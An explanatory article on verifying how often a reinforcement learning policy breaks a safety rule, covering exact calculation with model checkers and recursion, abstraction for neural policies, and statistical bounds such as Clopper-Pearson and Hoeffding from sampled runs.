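# Verifying the safety of a reinforcement learning policy from samples when the transition probabilities are unknown

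## The verification problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers use reinforcement learning for walking robots, driving, games and fine-tuning language models. Training produces a policy, a rule (often a neural network) for choosing an action in each situation. A policy that earns a high reward can still be unsafe. For example, a walking robot may be quick on average but fall over in one walk out of thirty.

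Verifying a policy means establishing how often it breaks a stated safety rule, or at least showing that it does so no more often than a stated limit. A verifier who knows exactly how the environment responds to each action can calculate this. In many applications nobody knows that, so the verifier has to run the policy and infer from the observed runs how future runs will go.

### Trajectories and the violation probability

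The usual setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the finite-horizon version by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a horizon H (the number of steps in a run) and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Verification replaces the reward with a distribution over starting states and a safety rule.

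A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, or a single action to each state if it is deterministic. Once the policy is fixed, there is no choice of action left, only random movement between states. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) describe this in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* as collapsing the decision process into a Markov chain.

A robot that is always steady, slipping or fallen can be modelled as a chain small enough to work with by hand. At each step, a steady robot starts slipping with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays steady. A slipping robot recovers to steady with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. A fallen robot stays down. The robot starts steady and runs for 20 steps, and the safety rule forbids falling. These probabilities already include the effect of the policy, so a more cautious gait would have different ones.

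The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. Its probability is a product, with one factor for the starting state and then, for each step, a factor for the action and a factor for the transition:

$$P(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

With a deterministic policy, the action factors all equal 1. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses the resulting form. If the robot stays steady for five steps, slips on the sixth and falls on the seventh, the trajectory has probability 0.99⁵ × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.00095. The thirteen remaining steps on the ground each contribute a factor of 1.

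The safety rule sorts trajectories into safe and unsafe. Prashant and Easwaran attach the label to whole trajectories and not to single states, because some rules concern a sequence: a vehicle may exceed a limit on its average speed over a stretch of road although no single moment of the drive settles the matter. The violation probability is then the total probability of the unsafe trajectories:

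$$p = \sum_{\tau\ \text{unsafe}} P(\tau)$$

The violation probability depends on the policy, the starting distribution and the environment. The same robot has a different violation probability on a wet floor than on a dry floor, so a bound established on the dry floor does not apply to the wet one.

Prashant and Easwaran write that the exact figure requires going through every possible trajectory. The slipping robot has 10,945 distinct unsafe trajectories over 20 steps and about 166 million over 40. A step-by-step recursion gives the same sum without listing them, but it requires the transition probabilities. Without those probabilities, a verifier cannot compute P(τ) for a single trajectory, even if it has the neural network and can compute every action factor.

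### Verifying a policy and training a safe one

Most research on safe reinforcement learning is about how to train a policy that satisfies a safety constraint. Akshay and colleagues call verification the dual question, in which the verifier already has a policy and must decide whether it is correct.

A fixed policy in an unchanging environment produces runs that all come from one distribution, so ordinary sampling theory applies. During training, every update changes the policy and the distribution of its runs. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) point out in *SPoRt* that a guarantee for one policy therefore does not transfer directly to the next, and they develop a separate argument to carry a bound from one to the other.

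Some training methods come with safety guarantees. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm satisfies a safety constraint throughout K policy updates, up to a margin due to bias and sampling error in the estimates. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability the user sets for each update. A user who wants 99% overall over 1,000 updates must therefore set δ̄ to 0.00001, which requires more runs. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, on a Unitree humanoid and a small drone, did not meet all the assumptions of the theorems. That seems a good reason to test the finished policy separately, even if the training method has a guarantee. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this by treating each trained policy as a black box and evaluating it on 10,000 independent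 episodes per test configuration.

### Why a limit on expected cost is not enough

The most common formulation of safe training is the constrained Markov decision process, which assigns a cost to each step and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay under a threshold. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a feasible policy this way. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list more than twenty representative works on this kind of constraint and only four that limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. They attribute the popularity of expected cost to the fact that it adds up over steps as reward does, so the same algorithms can handle both.

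Expected cost can nevertheless be a very poor measure of how often a policy violates the rule. For example, two warehouse robots might each run for 100 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step spent touching a shelf and a limit of 1 on expected cost.

- Robot A brushes a shelf exactly once in every run. Its expected cost is 1 and its violation probability is 1.
- Robot B runs cleanly 99 times out of 100. In the remaining run it gets stuck against a shelf for all 100 steps. Its expected cost is also 1, and its violation probability is 0.01.

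Both robots meet the limit. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) make the general point that under such a constraint "even safety violations in all trajectories are acceptable" if their amount stays below the threshold.

A sufficiently tight limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in a run also limits the probability of a violation. Let C be the number of unsafe steps. C is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected value of C. Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality, which bounds the chance that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their chances. For example, a limit of 0.01 on the expected value of C keeps the violation probability at or below 0.01. A limit of 1 or more gives no guarantee about the violation probability,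 since every probability is at most 1.

The tight limit is conservative. It would reject Robot B, which has a violation probability of 0.01, because the robot's expected number of unsafe steps is a hundred times the limit. A designer who trains under the tight limit may therefore give up reward without reducing the violation probability. For long horizons and a policy class that can represent any policy, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain bound the lost reward at roughly λ times the allowed violation probability, where λ measures how hard the tight constraint is to satisfy.

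The mismatch comes from adding costs over steps, not from taking the expectation. If a run costs 1 when it contains any violation and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is exactly the violation probability. Mestres and colleagues use this kind of whole-run cost to include probability limits in their training method. For verification, each sampled run then either contains a violation or does not, and the task is to bound the probability that a run contains one.

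### What the verifier can get at

How hard it is to verify a policy's safety depends on the verifier's access to the environment. At one extreme, the verifier knows the transition probabilities and needs no samples.

The next best thing to knowing the transition probabilities is having a simulator. Its code determines them, but usually nobody can work them out from it, so the verifier can only draw samples. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of simulator. The stronger kind, a generative model, returns a random next state for any state and action the user chooses. A local simulator is weaker because it can restart only from states that earlier runs have reached. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that local access is easy to arrange in most simulators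 because the user can save and reload the simulator's state.

With a physical machine, the verifier can often sample only whole episodes, starting each from the initial distribution, running the policy to the end and recording the result. In the slipping robot example, this gives far less information about falls for the same number of steps. A verifier who can place the robot in the slipping state can do so 1,000 times, using 1,000 steps, and see about 100 falls. Fifty whole episodes also take 1,000 steps, but they contain only about ten slips, most of which end in recovery.

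Finally, in the offline setting, the verifier has only a fixed set of trajectories logged under another policy, called the behaviour policy. These logs may include few of the situations the new policy would encounter. For example, even a long log from a robot that operated only on dry floors contains little data about slipping.

Chen and colleagues use "model-free" to describe methods rather than the types of access listed above. A model-based method first estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans with the estimate, while a model-free method estimates the quantity of interest directly. Either kind of method can use simulator draws, whole episodes or logs. Akshay and colleagues, for instance, assume only sampling access, but their positive result relies on learning an approximate model. Of the listed types of access, only known transition probabilities rule out a model-free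 method. Many authors use the term more loosely for any problem with unknown transition probabilities. The strict sense, working from sampled experience without knowing or estimating those probabilities, is the useful one here.

### The two numbers in a sampled guarantee

A finite sample cannot determine a violation probability exactly, and it may be unrepresentative. A guarantee from sampled runs therefore has two parameters, ε and δ: the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

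Suppose a verifier reports ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001 for the slipping robot. The value of ε means that at most one run in twenty ends in a fall. This bound can be false, because the sampled runs may by chance have contained unusually few falls. The value of δ limits how often this happens. If many verifiers each drew a fresh sample and followed the same procedure, at most about one in a thousand would report a false bound. The robot's true violation probability would be the same for all of them, since only their samples would differ. Such claims are called PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, where "probably" corresponds to δ and "approximately" to ε.

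The letters are not standard. For example, *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses ε for a limit on expected cost, and this limit can be any non-negative number. The table shows how much usage varies.

| Work | Symbol for the violation probability (allowed or bounded) | Symbol for the chance that the claim is false | Other meaning of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
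| Cloete and colleagues | ε | β | — |
| Prashant and Easwaran | ε₁, ε₂ | δ | — |
| Mestres and colleagues | δ | δ̄, per policy update | Estimation error |
| Chen and colleagues, on probabilistic constraints | δ | — | — |
| Akshay and colleagues | — | δ | Expected progress per step; probability of a rare transition |
| *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* | — | — | Limit on expected cost |

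The term "confidence" can also mislead. Prashant and Easwaran write "confidence δ" but set δ to 0.001, which makes sense only if δ is the probability of being wrong. To compare two published guarantees, a reader first needs to know which number describes the policy and which describes the sample.

Evidence about a violation probability comes from exact calculation, statistical bounds based on independent runs, theorems on what sampling cannot establish, safety certificates fitted to data, reweighted data, simulator experiments and the operating records of deployed machines.

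## Exact calculation when the transition probabilities are known

A verifier who knows the transition probabilities of a finite model can calculate the exact probability of violating a rule such as "never fall" without going through every trajectory. Prashant and Easwaran claim that the calculation requires every trajectory, which would make it infeasible for most runs longer than a few dozen steps. The slipping robot example is small enough to check by hand that this isn't required.

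### Listing every trajectory

A steady robot with H steps to go can continue in three ways. It can stay steady, which leaves H − 1 steps. It can slip and recover, which leaves H − 2. Or it can slip and fall, after which there is only one continuation, because a fallen robot stays down. So the number of trajectories for H steps is the number for H − 1, plus the number for H − 2, plus one. Each extra step multiplies the total by about 1.6.

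| Steps | Possible trajectories | Trajectories with a fall | Updates by recursion (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 232 | 88 | 20 |
| 20 | 28,656 | 10,945 | 40 |
| 40 | 433,494,436 | 165,580,140 | 80 |
| 100 | about 1.5 × 10²¹ | about 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 200 |

A computer that checked a billion trajectories per second would need nearly 50,000 years to get through the 100-step list. The 20-step list is manageable. Calculating the probability of each of the 10,945 trajectories with a fall, by multiplying its transition probabilities, and adding up the results gives 1.867%. Grouping these trajectories by how many slips the robot recovered from before it fell makes the sum easy to check.

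| Earlier slips with recovery | Trajectories | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1.7383% |
| 1 | 153 | 0.1238% |
| 2 or more | 10,773 | 0.0051% |
| All | 10,945 | 1.8672% |

The 19 simplest trajectories account for 93% of the violation probability. Summing only these gives a decent lower bound, but a verifier would need a further argument to know how much is missing.

### Backward recursion

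Most of the calculations in the list are repeated. By the Markov property, a robot that is steady after ten steps has the same chance of falling in the next ten whether it has slipped three times or never. Using the list means recalculating that chance for every possible history, although one calculation would be enough.

Backward recursion does it once. Let v_h(s) be the probability of a violation within the next h steps, starting from state s. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, give the standard definition. If s is unsafe, v_h(s) is 1 for every h. If s is safe, v_0(s) is 0, and for longer horizons

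$$v_h(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,v_{h-1}(s')$$

where P(s′ | s) is the transition probability under the fixed policy. In words, the risk over h steps is the average of the risks over h − 1 steps from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that state is. For the robot this gives two equations:

$$v_h(\text{steady})=0.99\,v_{h-1}(\text{steady})+0.01\,v_{h-1}(\text{slipping})$$

$$v_h(\text{slipping})=0.9\,v_{h-1}(\text{steady})+0.1$$

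With one step left, a steady robot cannot fall because it has to slip first. A slipping robot falls with probability 0.1. With two steps left, the steady robot's risk of falling is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The same calculation gives the remaining rows.

| Steps left | Risk from steady | Risk from slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00199 | 0.1009 |
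| 4 | 0.00298 | 0.10179 |
| 10 | 0.00889 | 0.10712 |
| 20 | 0.01867 | 0.11593 |

Twenty rounds of two updates, 40 in total, again give 1.867%. The same table gives a risk of about 11.6% for a robot that starts in the slipping state. Li and colleagues prove that a forward version of the calculation gives the same result as the backward one. The forward version starts with all the probability on the initial state, moves it through the chain one step at a time, and adds up the probability that arrives in the unsafe states.

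Enumeration is therefore sufficient in a finite model with a finite horizon, but not necessary. Without a fixed horizon, the risk can still be calculated exactly even when enumeration is impossible. Suppose that at each step a steady robot slips with probability 0.01, reaches a charging dock with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays steady, and that the run ends only at the dock or in a fall. Infinitely many trajectories end in a fall, so they cannot all be listed. But the risk x of a fall from steady and the risk y from slipping satisfy x = 0.98x + 0.01y and y = 0.9x + 0.1, which gives x = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

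The recursion can avoid examining every trajectory because the safety rules that people write down have patterns, which it exploits. If the labels that a safety rule gives to trajectories followed no pattern, any unexamined trajectory could change the sum, and Prashant and Easwaran would be right that a verifier has to look at each one. Their argument for sampling hardly depends on this claim, since they also point out, correctly, that a model-free learner does not have the distribution of trajectories, which would be reason enough to sample.

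### Model checkers

Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this kind of calculation on large models. Two widely used ones are PRISM and Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial that introduces Storm. The user describes the system by its variables and by commands that change them with stated probabilities, then writes the property in a formal logic. To find the probability that the robot reaches the fallen state within 20 steps, the user writes the query `P=? [ F<=20 "fallen" ]`.

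Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021) describe the calculation in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*. For each state, the model checker stores the probability of reaching the target within i steps, then multiplies by the matrix of transition probabilities to get the probabilities for i + 1, without storing the paths. The result is exact up to a small numerical error. Storm computes the probability on the whole chain, whereas simulation estimates it from sampled paths (*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, 2026).

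A trained policy usually reaches only a fraction of the possible states, so the model to be checked is smaller. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool of the same name to verify a neural network that orders platelets for a blood bank. The tool starts from the initial state, finds the network's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the Markov chain built to calculate the probability of a stockout has only 5,209. The model checker Storm then calculated a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps.

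The same chain also gives a 1.5% probability that stock hits zero without first passing through a low level of one to four units, so about half of all stockouts would come without a low-stock warning. Gross also used the full model to compute the best achievable policy, which has a stockout probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Simulation would need around three billion runs, on average, to produce one stockout under that policy.

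A risk that small holds in the model but probably not in any real blood bank. Gross cuts off daily demand at 20 units. On a Wednesday, when average demand is 8 units, the cut-off discards outcomes with a total probability of roughly 0.00009 under the original distribution, which is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the reported risk. The 2.9% figure for the trained policy is much less sensitive to this sort of omission, but it still depends on demand rates from a single Dutch region.

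Some policies choose their actions at random. The verifier then has to average over the actions as well:

$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares this calculation with a faster method that keeps only the most likely action in each state. In a climbing game, the faster method gave a collision probability of 0 and the full calculation gave 1. The rarely chosen actions led to collisions, and with no limit on the length of a run, they were bound to come up eventually. The full calculation used a chain of 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half, with nearly all of that time spent building the chain. The comparison is a good reason to verify a policy exactly as it will run, including any randomness.

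This approach works for networks of any size, since the tool only needs the network's output in each state. But the set of states must be finite, and the policy must choose each action based only on the current state.

### Rules about the whole run

The recursion works because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. For some safety rules, it does not. Suppose the rule forbids the robot to slip twice in one run and ignores falls. Knowing that the robot is steady with ten steps left is not enough to calculate its probability of breaking the rule, because that probability is higher if it has already slipped once.

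The verifier can fix this by adding the missing history to the state. Here it splits "steady" into "steady, no slips yet" and "steady, one slip so far", and adds a state for "has slipped twice". The robot now has five states instead of three. The same recursion then gives a violation probability of 1.37% over 20 steps.

Other rules need much more memory. For example, to check a limit on a vehicle's average speed over a 600-second drive, with speed recorded each second as a whole number from 0 to 30 metres per second, the verifier has to track the distance covered so far. That distance can take 18,001 values, so each original state may become 18,001 states. For rules written in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, verifiers build an automaton that keeps the necessary memory and combine it with the model. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini warn in *A Survey on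 the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system.

Limits on total cost are computationally hard to check. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study Markov chains in which each transition has a whole-number cost, and ask whether the total stays within a budget B with at least a given probability. The obvious method keeps a copy of every state for each possible cost so far, up to B. Its running time is polynomial in B but exponential in the number of digits of B, because each extra digit multiplies the number of copies by about ten. A budget of one million has only seven digits but may require a million copies of every state.

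This difficulty is provably inherent in the problem, not just in the obvious method. For chains without loops, which include any run unrolled over a fixed number of steps, the problem is PP-complete. PP contains all of NP, so an algorithm that always ran in polynomial time would imply P = NP. For chains with loops, the problem is solvable in polynomial memory, but it is at least as hard as deciding whether an arithmetic circuit outputs a positive number.

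The proof for loop-free chains relies on a problem about counting subsets. For example, in a 50-step chain where step i adds cost aᵢ with probability one half and nothing otherwise, the probability of staying within the budget is the number of subsets of the 50 costs whose total fits the budget, divided by 2⁵⁰. If the costs are large and irregular, nearly every subset has a different total, so different histories almost never lead to the same state. The recursion can then rarely reuse a result and may take about as much work as listing every history.

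This is a worst case, and small budgets in coarse units do not cause this difficulty. The hardness also concerns exact answers. Sampling can still give a rough estimate of the probability with little computation, because a simulated run is easy to add up however large the budget is.

### Too many states

Even with a simple rule, there can be too many states for an exact calculation. Twenty robots that are each steady, slipping or fallen have 3²⁰ joint states, about 3.5 billion. If the robots never affect one another, the verifier can avoid the joint model. Each robot stays up with probability 0.98133, so the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.98133²⁰, or about 31%. If a fallen robot can trip others, that formula is no longer valid, and the verifier must use the joint states or find some other structure to exploit.

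Holtzen and colleagues give an example in which this soon becomes a problem. Each of n factories starts and stops striking with its own probabilities, and the task is to calculate the probability that all of them are on strike at the same time at some point within ten days. Storm and PRISM could not get beyond 15 factories in half an hour. Rubicon, the alternative that Holtzen and colleagues propose, goes back to summing over paths, but stores them in a compressed diagram in which paths share their common parts, so it doesn't have to list them one by one. It handled models with about ten times as many states.

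Li and colleagues instead speed up the state-by-state calculation by running it on a graphics card. On the hardest instances that any competing tool could finish, their tool Tessa was more than 100 times faster. Its running time grows linearly with the horizon, as the recursion suggests, but still exponentially with the number of components. They report that existing tools generally use less memory on models in which each state has few successors.

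### Continuous states and neural policies

Positions, angles and speeds are continuous, so a table can't have one row per state. The usual solution is abstraction, which means dividing the states into finitely many regions and calculating with those. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two common results of abstraction, an ordinary finite decision process and an interval decision process. In the interval process, each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value.

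*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, an early algorithm of this kind for neural policies. Bacci and Parker trained networks to balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and assumed that each action accidentally executes twice with probability 0.2. For a single starting position, the safety calculation is finite, because seven steps with two outcomes each give at most 128 trajectories. But they wanted a guarantee for ranges of starting positions, which contain infinitely many points.

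MOSAIC covers the state space with boxes. For each box, it computes bounds on the network's output. If the bounds do not determine which action the network takes, it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation. It then computes where the states in each of the resulting boxes can move and finds the largest failure probability consistent with this model. This probability is an upper bound for every state in the starting box, but it may be far too high because the calculation can combine movements that no single starting state could produce.

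Even a horizon of seven steps required up to about 225,000 abstract states for the pendulum and 75,000 for the cart, with run times of roughly 50 and 30 minutes, whereas training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same two researchers, uses interval models to extend the approach to policies that choose actions probabilistically.

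*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) drops the limit on the horizon. Each state consists of whole numbers within fixed ranges, but there are too many states to enumerate. The method groups states by whether they satisfy a few conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, and computes the worst-case violation probability of the grouped model, which is an upper bound for the real policy. It then takes the most likely unsafe paths in the grouped model and checks whether the real policy can follow them from a single starting state. If it can, their total probability is a lower bound. Otherwise, the method adds a condition that splits the groups more finely and repeats.

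They tested it on 32 combinations of task and policy, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory each. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The table gives five of the results, all for policies without a filter on inapplicable actions.

| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Bounds on the violation probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
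| Stacking 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| Stacking 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | Hit the limit |
| Package transport | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | Hit the limit |

The method finished on 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of those 16, it showed that the policy was almost certain to fail from some starting state. The lowest upper bound on the violation probability was 0.19, so the experiments did not certify any policy at a level that a safety engineer would accept. This is partly because even the best certified policy is unsafe, with a violation probability of at least 0.17. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work on a policy whose true violation probability was one in ten thousand.

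General-purpose model checkers did much worse on the same problems. Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into the checkers' input languages, and every configuration ran out of time or memory on every instance, except that Storm solved a six-block task in 180 seconds. The specialised method took less than 80 seconds on that task.

A more mature family of tools checks the network alone. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the tool tries to prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within the expected noise. The check does not involve the environment, so it requires no transition probabilities, but it also cannot produce a violation probability. They point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail because errors build up over a long run.

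### Why the recursion does not help a model-free verifier

Both calculations for the robot require the transition probabilities 0.99, 0.01, 0.9 and 0.1, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the chance of slipping at each step were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the violation probability over 20 steps would be 3.67% instead of 1.87%. Without the transition probabilities, a verifier cannot perform even one update of the recursion, and it cannot use the list either. It could estimate the probabilities from data and run the recursion on the estimates, but errors in the estimates would then affect the result.

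## Bounds from independent sampled trajectories

Statistical model checking can bound the probability that a policy violates a safety rule without estimating the transition probabilities. The verifier runs the policy many times, records whether each run broke the rule, and computes the bound from those records.

### From an unknown environment to a coin

If the environment resets before every run and the policy stays the same, the runs are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the verifier labels each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The labels are then independent coin flips, each equal to 1 with the unknown violation probability p. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) treat the episodes of a model-free learner this way in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*.

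The environment affects the record only through p, so the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the state space. The three-state slipping robot and a team of twenty robots with 3.5 billion joint states would produce statistically indistinguishable records if they had the same violation probability. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their certificates, which they computed for simulated walking and running robots with continuous states.

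However, the verifier discards nearly all the information in each trajectory. The labels don't show why the robot falls or how often it would fall from a different starting state.

### When no run contains a violation

Suppose a verifier plans N runs and will report "p is at most ε" only if all of them are safe. The report is false only if p is above ε and all N runs are safe anyway. The chance of N safe runs is (1 − p)^N, which is less than (1 − ε)^N when p is above ε. The report therefore has confidence 1 − δ if

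$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For small ε, the required N is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 3/ε at 95% confidence.

| Bound ε | Runs at δ = 0.05 | Runs at δ = 0.001 | Time at δ = 0.05, one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 5 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 50 hours |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 6.9 million | 5.7 years |

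The number of runs needed depends more on the violation probability ε than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the number of runs by 2.3, whereas dividing ε by ten multiplies it by ten. The number of runs in the one-in-a-million row is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a single physical robot.

Tests on real hardware are usually far smaller than any of these. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of trials per setting at 10 to 60, because people have to reset the scene by hand. At 95% confidence, ten safe runs show only that the violation probability is at most 26%, and sixty lower that bound to 4.9%.

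The test also fails many good policies. A policy with p = 0.005, half the limit of 0.01, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. A verifier can make such a policy more likely to pass by planning more runs and allowing some violations. Each plan in the table certifies p ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence.

| Violations allowed | Runs | Chance that a policy with p = 0.005 passes |
|---|---|---|
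| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

### When some runs contain violations

The run counts in that table come from the Clopper-Pearson bound, which extends the zero-violation argument to any number of violations. For a candidate value p, the chance of seeing k or fewer violations in N runs is

$$F(k;N,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j}$$

This chance falls as p rises, because a more dangerous policy is less likely to produce a record this good. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance equals δ. When k = 0, the sum is just (1 − p)^N, which gives the zero-violation bound again.

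Suppose the slipping robot falls in 19 of 1,000 runs. If its violation probability were 2%, the chance of 19 or fewer falls would be 47%. At 2.5% the chance is 13%, and at 3% it is about 2%. The chance drops to 5% at a violation probability of roughly 2.8%, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Software computes this bound directly as the 95% quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, for k falls in N runs. *CORE-RL* uses this formula for black-box policies.

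For the robot, the exact calculation gave a violation probability of 1.867%, so this bound is true. It would have been false if the 1,000 runs had contained 11 falls or fewer, which has a probability of about 4%. In general, the bound is false only when the runs contain so few violations k that F(k; N, p) is below δ at the true p, and the probability of this is less than δ. This guarantee applies for every p and every N, with no large-sample approximation. The actual chance of error is usually a bit less than δ (here 4% instead of 5%) because violations come in whole numbers.

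### Hoeffding's inequality and the price of an estimate

Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, since it has a simple formula. If p̂ is the observed fraction of violations, then with confidence 1 − δ

$$p \le \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The margin added to p̂ does not depend on the outcomes of the runs. It has to be wide enough for p = 1/2, where the labels vary most, so it is much too wide for a policy that rarely fails.

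| Record | Clopper-Pearson bound (95%) | Hoeffding bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 violations in 1,000 runs | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 19 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 500 in 1,000 | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| 0 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% |

With Hoeffding's inequality, a verifier would need about 1.5 million safe runs to certify ε = 0.001, about 500 times the 2,995 that suffice. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of quantities that can take values other than 0 and 1, such as the total cost of a run, if those quantities have known limits, because Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply to them.

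Estimating p to within a given error is a different task from showing that it is small. The verifier then wants an interval that contains p and extends at most ε on either side of the estimate. The two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 1.8 million runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that ε = 0.01 takes 18,445 runs by the same formula and at most 9,701 with a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. At ε = 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson interval still takes nearly a million runs in the worst case.

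The required number of runs is this high partly because it has to work for any value of p. The observed fraction typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/N), which is smaller when p is small. Estimating the slipping robot's 1.867% to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 70,000 runs, but a verifier who doesn't know p can't plan on that number. Budde and colleagues suggest using part of δ for a rough first interval, then choosing the number of remaining runs based on it. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. For a zero-violation bound, cutting ε to a tenth takes only ten times as many, because the verifier only needs enough runs that a policy worse than ε would probably have failed at least once.

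A reader therefore needs to know whether a paper's ε is an upper bound on the violation probability p or the error allowed in estimating p. For example, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) reports violation probabilities for cart-pole and quadrotor policies from statistical model checking with ε and δ both set to 1%. With 99% confidence, certifying p ≤ 0.01 would take 459 runs, all without a violation, and estimating p to within 0.01 by Hoeffding's inequality would take 26,492 runs.

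Most safety decisions depend on an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If the limit is 0.001, it matters little whether the true probability is 0.0002 or 0.0004, and an estimate with an error of ±0.001 could not distinguish them anyway.

### Intervals that miss more often than promised

The coverage of an interval method is the probability, over the draw of the runs, that the interval contains the true p. A 95% method should have coverage of at least 95% for every p, but many textbook methods don't. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) explains that several of them reach 95% only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1. A safe policy has p close to 0, so good coverage at p = 0.4 doesn't make the interval reliable for that policy.

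The Wald interval, the most familiar of these, is p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). If no run contains a violation, p̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, as if the verifier had proved the policy perfectly safe. The slipping robot has a 39% chance of completing 50 runs without a fall, so its "95%" interval from 50 runs contains the true probability of a fall only about 61% of the time.

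Budde and colleagues classify the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals as unsound because their coverage can fall below the stated confidence level. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is sound. Hoeffding's inequality is also sound, but they advise against using it for probabilities because it needs more samples to reach the same precision.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft first listed the popular Wilson interval with a continuity correction (a small widening to allow for whole-number counts) as sound. Within a year, they and two co-authors, Budde and Hartmanns, classed it as unsound. Its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1, the conditions under which a safety verifier works.

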